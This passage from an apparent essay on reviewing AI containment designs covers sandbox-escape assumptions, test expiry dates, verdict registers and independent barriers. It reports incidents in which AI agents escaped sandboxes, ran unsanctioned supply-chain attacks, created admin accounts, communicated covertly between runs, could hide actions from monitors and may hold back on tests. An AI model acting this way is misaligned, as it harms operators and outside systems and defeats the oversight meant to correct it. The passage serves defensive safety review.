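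The main difficulty with A2, the assumption that the agent cannot break out of the container and virtual machine, is that nobody has measured the threshold. Suppose the model's horizon is 14 hours and the reviewer guesses that escaping the virtual machine would take an expert 400 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the margin lasts almost 23 months. If the right figure is 40 hours, the margin lasts about 7 months. A tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date when the margin runs out by nearly 16 months, whatever the model's horizon.

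An 80% success rate is also the wrong standard for 20,000 runs a month. At that volume, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts succeeds about twice a month, which is already dangerous to the design, and it reaches that rate on a given task before it reaches 80%. The time horizon therefore tends to make the margin look longer than it is.

### More attacks, or more skilful ones?

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a cyber exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk. UK AISI turned off Astra's cyber filters to see what it would attempt without them. GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed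 one in 6.3% of runs. Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

That is a 4.6-fold increase between two successive models, but it doesn't measure skill alone. The rate of completed attacks is the share of runs in which the model tries, multiplied by the share of those tries that succeed. In an invented example, both models might try in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 21% of those tries and Astra in 97%. Or both might succeed in 90% of tries, with Sol trying in 7% of runs and Astra in about 32%. Both cases fit the published percentages, but the first is a change in capability and the second a change in propensity.

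The result is weaker evidence about capability because another model generated the simulated systems' responses, so an attack that succeeded there might fail against real software. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which UK AISI considers the main limitation.

Astra's handling of permission suggests that propensity matters a good deal here. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions so that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

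OpenAI found a change in the opposite direction. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The two results are compatible, since a model may behave better in ordinary coding work and worse in a security exercise. A reviewer should therefore treat findings about propensity as expired when either the model or the tasks change. For A1 and A2, UK AISI's result is a reason to retest, but it is not an estimate of Astra's chance of escaping.

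### Models that run before anyone has finished testing them

Agents start working in sandboxes during training, often months before release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Tests required before public release would have come too late for that model.

OpenAI changed its practice while it was still assessing Astra. It now requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and then restricts their deployment for a period before more staff can use them as coding agents. It paused workloads that didn't meet its new safeguards. According to OpenAI, it restarted a large training run on August 28, after the new requirements were in place, and kept some smaller ones on hold.

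These measures are sensible, but an alignment evaluation is mostly evidence about propensity. A containment design that relies on the model being unable to do something also needs a capability result for the checkpoint that will run. Until that result exists, the reviewer should treat A1 and A2 as false for the new checkpoint and ask whether the other barriers are enough.

A model keeps changing during training, and a reviewer can't test every checkpoint, but she can require a safety margin that covers the gap between tests. If the laboratory tests every *i* months, takes *e* months to finish a test and act on it, and the capability doubles every *d* months, the margin must be at least 2^((*i* + *e*)/*d*). With tests every three months, one month to act and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the model must be at least 1.8 times below the level that matters. If the doubling time is 2.9 months,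 the factor rises to 2.6. A single training run may improve a model much faster than the industry average, so a long run also needs tests at set points in training.

### Triggers for a new test

The invented laboratory could use these triggers.

| Trigger | What lapses | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or checkpoint, including one for internal use only | Every assumption about capability or propensity | Don't rely on them until the tests finish |
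| A larger budget, new tools or permissions, or a better agent program than in the test | A1 to A4, wherever the evidence is a failed test | Repeat the tests at the new limits |
| A new release or setting of the mirror or virtual machine | The assumptions that depend on it | Check connections and run a short test the same day, then a full test |
| A published flaw in software that runs can reach | A1 or A2 | Pause the affected runs, install the repair and test again |
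| A sharp rise in outside test results, or an escape elsewhere | The matching assumption | Bring the next test forward |
| An unexplained crash, or signs of contact between runs | The matching assumption | Stop the runs and investigate |
| The expiry date | Everything that still rests on the old test | Repeat the tests |

If the trigger for new software cancels the laboratory's permission to work after every update, engineers will have a reason to postpone updates, which would leave known flaws unfixed. The laboratory should install security fixes immediately and use the short test to decide whether ordinary runs can continue during the full test. Runs without cyber filters should wait for the full test's result.

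Published frameworks cover the model better than its surroundings. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to new frontier models and to significant agents that the company deploys only internally. It also covers deployment changes that make an earlier capability report no longer reasonably applicable. These conditions are close to the triggers for new models and new tools, but OpenAI judges what counts as significant.

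The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the version published in July 2025, developers agree to update their report on a model when its justification no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing power per task. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If capability doubles every 4.7 months, the best model would be about 2.4 times as capable after six months, so this schedule is too slow for a finding with only a twofold margin.

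California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Act doesn't require developers to retest a sandbox after its settings change, so a laboratory could comply while relying on a test of its package server as it was set up a year earlier.

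### An expiry date for A2

The reviewer should not count the container as protection against a strong model, because one model had solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench within two months of its publication. The date for A2 therefore depends on the virtual machine.

Suppose the laboratory has given the model full control inside a virtual machine on a spare computer, with planted flaws of increasing difficulty. The model could exploit flaws that would take a specialist about 10 hours, but none that would take about 40. It found no way out of the version without planted flaws. If the reviewer assumes that a real escape is about as hard as the flaws the model could not exploit, *m* is 4. This is a guess, because the real virtual machine may contain an easier flaw that nobody knows about.

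Because the guess is uncertain, she uses the shortest doubling time in the table, 2.9 months, which gives 5.9 months. She then reserves a factor of 2 for a model that arrives ahead of the trend. That leaves a margin of one doubling, or 2.9 months, which she rounds to 90 days.

A test that ended on February 1, 2027 would support A2 until May 2. If the laboratory plans to switch to a new model on March 15, the register entry should give March 15 as the expiry date. If somebody publishes a flaw in the virtualization software on February 20, A2 lapses that day and stays out of use until the repaired version passes a test. The 90-day limit is a backstop for changes that nobody reports to the reviewer, such as a supplier improving a model without renaming it.

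The laboratory can enforce the date by connecting the register to the software that starts runs. Before each run, that software would compare the checkpoint, token limit, permissions and software versions with those in the register. It would block the run if any of them differed or the date had passed.

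## Reaching a verdict and repairing a design that fails the check

Once the reviewer has the evidence for each assumption and knows when it lapses, she must give one of four verdicts on whether the laboratory may rely on it.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What the laboratory may do |
|---|---|---|
| Supported within stated limits | The model failed, for lack of ability, a test on the real configuration or a close copy that would probably have refuted the claim | Rely on the claim, up to its limits and until it expires |
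| Untested | No current test bears on the claim | Treat the assumption as false until someone tests it |
| Unsupported by the evidence offered | Results exist, but they concern other software, include too few sound attempts or establish only a weaker claim | Treat the assumption as false, and narrow the claim or get better evidence |
| Contradicted | Somebody has confirmed a case of what the claim rules out, or more successes than its tolerated rate can plausibly explain | Stop the runs that depend on it and repair the design |

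A supported claim may still be too weak for the design. If a model fails in all 300 sound attempts to leave its virtual machine, the reviewer can mark "it escapes in at most 1% of runs" as supported. A laboratory that makes 20,000 runs a month probably needs a much lower rate, so the reviewer may accept the claim and still reject the design.

Evidence can contradict a claim only if it comes from the configuration the claim describes, but it needn't involve a model. If an engineer stores a file on the mirror from inside a run, that contradicts A1, the assumption that the agent cannot exploit the mirror.

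The agent's reason for acting also doesn't affect the verdict. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US government agencies, defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this excludes attacks caused by malicious instructions planted in what the agent reads. The exclusion makes sense for studying what models do on their own initiative. But an agent that breaks a barrier because of planted instructions has still shown that it can break the barrier, so the reviewer should mark the assumption as contradicted.

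Repairing a design changes its verdict from contradicted to untested. But OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations in July 2026 as soon as it had patched its package server. NIST, NSA and CISA now ask operators to confirm, before restarting, that monitors, logs, outbound rules and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That check alone might not have been enough in July, because the outbound rules worked and the agents went around them. Someone also needed to test the repaired server by attacking it.

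### Why "untested" doesn't mean "supported"

A missing test gives no information about the model, so the reviewer's estimate of the risk should not change. When a project is late, reviewers can easily mistake an empty evidence column for an absence of problems.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that successful attacks in evaluations set a minimum for security measures. Protection has to cover what the model has shown it can do and go further by an unknown amount. A laboratory can't know even this minimum until it has tested its model.

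Treating "untested" as "supported" would also reward laboratories for not testing. A laboratory that tested all five assumptions and found one false would have to stop and make repairs, while a laboratory that tested nothing could carry on.

The rule is strict, but it applies only to assumptions that the design depends on. If it required laboratories to test everything, it would stop most work, because no laboratory can do that. A laboratory can also change the design so that it no longer needs a given assumption, which sometimes takes less effort than testing it.

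### The completed register

The entries below are invented, like the design.

| Assumption | Evidence offered | Main weakness | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the agent cannot exploit the mirror | 500 failed attacks on a copy of the mirror | Only 250 count, so the success rate could be 1.2%, while A1 allows 1 in 2 million | Unsupported | Take away the mirror and put a read-only copy of approved packages on each virtual machine |
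| A2: the agent cannot break out of the container and virtual machine | No escapes in 300 trials with full control inside a virtual machine | The rate could still be 1%, and the software may have unknown flaws | Supported up to 1% of runs, until May 2, 2027 | Add network controls that an escaped agent could not change |
| A3: runs cannot contact each other | A network diagram with no link between runs | An engineer fetched a rare package in one run and could tell from another that the mirror now held it | Contradicted | Stop sharing the mirror and the credential; give sensitive runs separate hardware |
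| A4: reports carry no hidden messages | None; the plan only says that a monitor exists | Nobody has tried to get a message past the monitor | Untested | Use fixed answers for routine runs; keep free text away from other agents |
| A5: the capability tests showed the model's full ability | The same 500 failed attacks | The model refused in 120, gave up early in 90 and crashed the sandbox in 40 | Unsupported | Claim only a stated margin between test and deployment, and repeat the spoiled runs |

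The design fails as it stands. The verdict on A3 is enough to stop the runs, because the risk estimates treat each run separately. The laboratory should start the repairs by removing the mirror, which makes A1 unnecessary and closes the easiest route between runs. It should wait to deal with the spoiled attacks on the mirror until it knows whether it still needs one.

### Choosing a repair

The best repair is usually to remove the design's dependence on an assumption about the model's capabilities, because the laboratory then doesn't have to measure the skill in question. If each virtual machine has a read-only copy of the packages, the laboratory no longer needs millions of test attempts to support A1. A server still has to download the packages and build the copies, but agents can't send it anything.

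The laboratory also has to clear out whatever agents left on the old service. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. In another run, agents regained administrator control of the package server using material that earlier agents had left in its cache, so a new service is easier to trust than one that has been cleaned after such a compromise.

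The laboratory can't remove the reports, so for A4 it can limit their capacity instead, by requiring fixed answers from routine runs.

A laboratory can also reduce the number of opportunities. If the success rate is 1 in 10,000, cutting the month's runs from 20,000 to 2,000 lowers the chance of at least one success from 86% to 18%, but gives up nine-tenths of the work. Removing only the runs most likely to cause trouble loses less work. In the invented mix of tasks, nearly all the expected attacks came from blocked tasks, so the laboratory could prevent them by giving up 5% of its runs. That works only if staff can recognise blocked tasks in advance, which OpenAI says is difficult at its scale, and if the model's behaviour on the other tasks doesn't change. A laboratory should therefore reduce opportunities only in addition to using a barrier.

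Detecting and stopping an attack works when the harm takes longer than the response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded the system after studying that incident, so the replay is better evidence of how the system would handle a similar incident than of how it would handle a new kind of attack.

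Monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Under the response plan that OpenAI published in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says a central control called the Control Room can then stop further model output within 35 seconds. Together, these steps could take about 46 minutes. That would have been fast enough to prevent the breach of Hugging Face, but not necessarily to stop the malicious package that an Anthropic model uploaded, which 15 real systems ran in about an hour. It would be far too slow for a credential hidden in a report.

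Monitoring also assumes that the agent is not capable of hiding its actions from the monitor. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

If none of these repairs is ready, the laboratory can pause the work. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A laboratory can pause work without making any claim about the model's ability, but it must have a complete list of what is running. OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all workloads that used the family of research models behind the July attack, then found another version still in use on July 29. It sensibly required separate approval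 to restart each workload, even for lower-risk cyber evaluations.

### Why barriers must be independent

The remaining repair, and the one A2 needs, is another barrier. How much it helps depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the existing one. Suppose each of two barriers fails in 1% of runs. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01% of runs. Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If *p* is the failure rate of each barrier and *β* the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately

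*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 1% and *β* = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second about 0.008%, for a total of about 0.11%. That is 11 times the figure under independence, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Barriers, each failing in 1% of runs | Chance that all fail | Expected in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 0.01% | 2 |
| Two, with a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% | 22 |
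| Three, with a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.10% | 20 |
| Two, with a hundredth of failures shared | 0.02% | 4 |

Adding a third barrier with the same weakness prevents only about two of the 22 failures, while removing most of the shared cause prevents 18. A reviewer who has time for only one improvement should therefore look for a weakness the existing barriers share before asking for another barrier.

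Control of OpenAI's package server gave agents a way to change the company's network boundary, although the two would have looked like separate barriers on a diagram. After regaining control of the server, the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and created new connections that may have exposed part of the internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

In the invented design, the reviewer should look for shared administrator accounts, configuration files, software and suppliers, and check which model does the monitoring. If the monitor comes from the same family as the agent, they may share blind spots, and text that misleads one may mislead the other. For A2, the extra network control should sit on a separate device, and nobody should be able to change its settings from the computers that host the runs.

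The laboratory can test directly whether the two barriers are independent. It gives the attacking model full control of one, as if that barrier had already failed, and checks whether the other holds.

### What OpenAI's redesign changed

OpenAI used most of these repairs after July 2026. It removed Artifactory, the package server, from the research environment, so the design no longer depends on agents being unable to exploit that server. It still depends on agents being unable to exploit any other service they can reach. Some workloads may use a service that supplies stored copies of internet pages, and OpenAI's August plan allowed some lower-risk research to fetch live pages case by case. By November, OpenAI had ruled out live internet access for frontier training.

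OpenAI also requires high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, so a container escape alone shouldn't give an agent control of the underlying computer. The design still assumes that agents can rarely break out of the virtual machine, as the invented design does in A2.

OpenAI now has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the computing cluster. Other measures should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits, the weakness that agents had found in the cloud systems. With two layers, OpenAI depends less on either set of rules being perfect, but it still assumes that no single mistake opens both. The September escape, which happened after this work began, started with a single configuration error.

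Errors of that kind are the best argument for having OpenAI's strongest models attack the environment continuously. Frequent attacks can catch a bad setting soon after somebody introduces it, so OpenAI no longer has to assume that the environment stays as its engineers built it. But a clean result still depends on A5. If the attacking models hold back, or miss flaws that a later model will find, the environment will look safer than it is.

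The tests are also dangerous because they involve telling a capable model to escape. The US agencies advise using AI systems for such tests only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. A laboratory therefore needs an outer barrier that doesn't depend on the barriers the model is attacking.

Shared hardware remains the least settled part of the redesign. OpenAI's attacking agents found ways to communicate through the hardware's side effects, and separate network layers don't stop two runs on the same machine from affecting each other's speed. Unless sensitive runs have their own machines, the design still includes a version of A3.

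### Should a designer assume that the model can do anything?

Designers could avoid some of this work by assuming that the model can do anything. They wouldn't have to argue about elicitation, and no findings would lapse with each new model. Barnett and Thiergart provide much of the case for this approach, although they don't propose it as a design rule. They doubt that evaluators can draw out everything a misaligned system could do on its own, and conclude that evaluations shouldn't be the main way to ensure that AI systems are safe.

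Official advice has moved in this direction. The US agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". OpenAI advises against ever assuming that any single control is fully robust, and warns that models may attack the control systems themselves.

Taken literally, though, the assumption rules out every design, because a model that could do anything could break any firewall and persuade whoever reads its one-word answers. Even the agencies recommend barriers, including a monitored gateway for whatever network access agents need. They expect agents to find weaknesses but still assume the agents won't defeat every control.

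A worst-case design would also rule out much useful work, including work for which OpenAI's employees let models use the wider internet, Slack, code stores and internal systems. For this internal use, OpenAI says it relies more on alignment and system-level controls than it does in training. In other words, it partly replaces claims about what a model can't do with claims about what the model won't do.

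I think this is the weakest point of the worst-case position. A laboratory that gives up every capability assumption must either stop the work or rely on the model's propensities, and Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring those. A failed attack on a copied mirror is limited evidence, but it is easier to interpret than a model's good behaviour in a test it may have recognised.

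OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases for training falls between assuming that the model can't escape and assuming that it can do everything. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under the guidelines, developers do a safety analysis, then attack the sandbox with versions of the model saved during frontier training and fix the weaknesses those versions find.

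According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the attacks should cover every service the model could touch. Developers should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them, limit how often a model may recognise tests before work must stop, and have monitoring that can pause a run automatically. These are useful requirements for evidence, and a reviewer could check most of them, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the models inside or outside the company. A saved version is also older than the model that the next stretch of training will produce, so the evidence needs a margin for improvement between tests.

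Researchers who study safety cases don't generally require worst-case assumptions either. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires only that a system be acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use inability arguments for weaker systems but would need arguments about safeguards for more dangerous ones.

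Independent reviewers also test narrower claims. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has agreed to assess four such claims at OpenAI: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Only the last claim is partly about capability, since it would be false if a model could hide its reasoning. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra had already cast doubt on that claim.

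A workable middle course is to assume that an agent fully controls one component at a time. The designer starts with the mirror, then takes the virtual machine and the monitor, and checks in each case that something else prevents serious harm. OpenAI similarly describes its new architecture as one that allows for the compromise of any individual workload, service or computer. A design that passes this check would still assume that the agent can't defeat two independent barriers before anyone stops it. But it could survive one mistaken finding, and the laboratory could test it by giving a model control of each component in turn.

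### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer can't reach these verdicts from the design document alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, after the July incident, METR said outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. A containment reviewer should also have a live sandbox, the scripts that build it, and logs that neither the agents nor the team under review can change.

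Outside reviewers have had only some of this. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between July 21 and August 11. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted and used company devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The company says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the patches, so for an outsider they count as untested on the scale above.

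In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see material including saved model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

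In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. This is a serious gap for containment, because a study of the model's alignment wouldn't have uncovered the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test machines online.

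A reviewer's independence depends partly on whom she works for. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which may make its work more useful to them but less useful as a public check. An internal reviewer can have better access than any outsider, but her manager may be responsible for the project's deadline. She should report to someone who isn't responsible for that deadline, and an outsider should repeat a sample of her tests.

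Recent rules do little to guarantee any of this. The US agencies recommend independent auditors, but their guidance is voluntary. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. California went further in September by enacting two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

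The power to stop work matters as much as access. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly identified the misuse of the package server but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI is now building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert. The US agencies leave the decision to start or resume work to senior leaders, who should go ahead only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

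Leaders should make that decision, since they are accountable for it, but stopping should be easier than starting. In the invented laboratory, the reviewer or anyone on call could halt the runs that depend on a contradicted assumption without asking permission. To restart them, the laboratory would need a new verdict from the reviewer and a signature from the person accountable for the design. If that person wanted to go ahead against the reviewer's verdict, the register should record the decision, the reason and their name.
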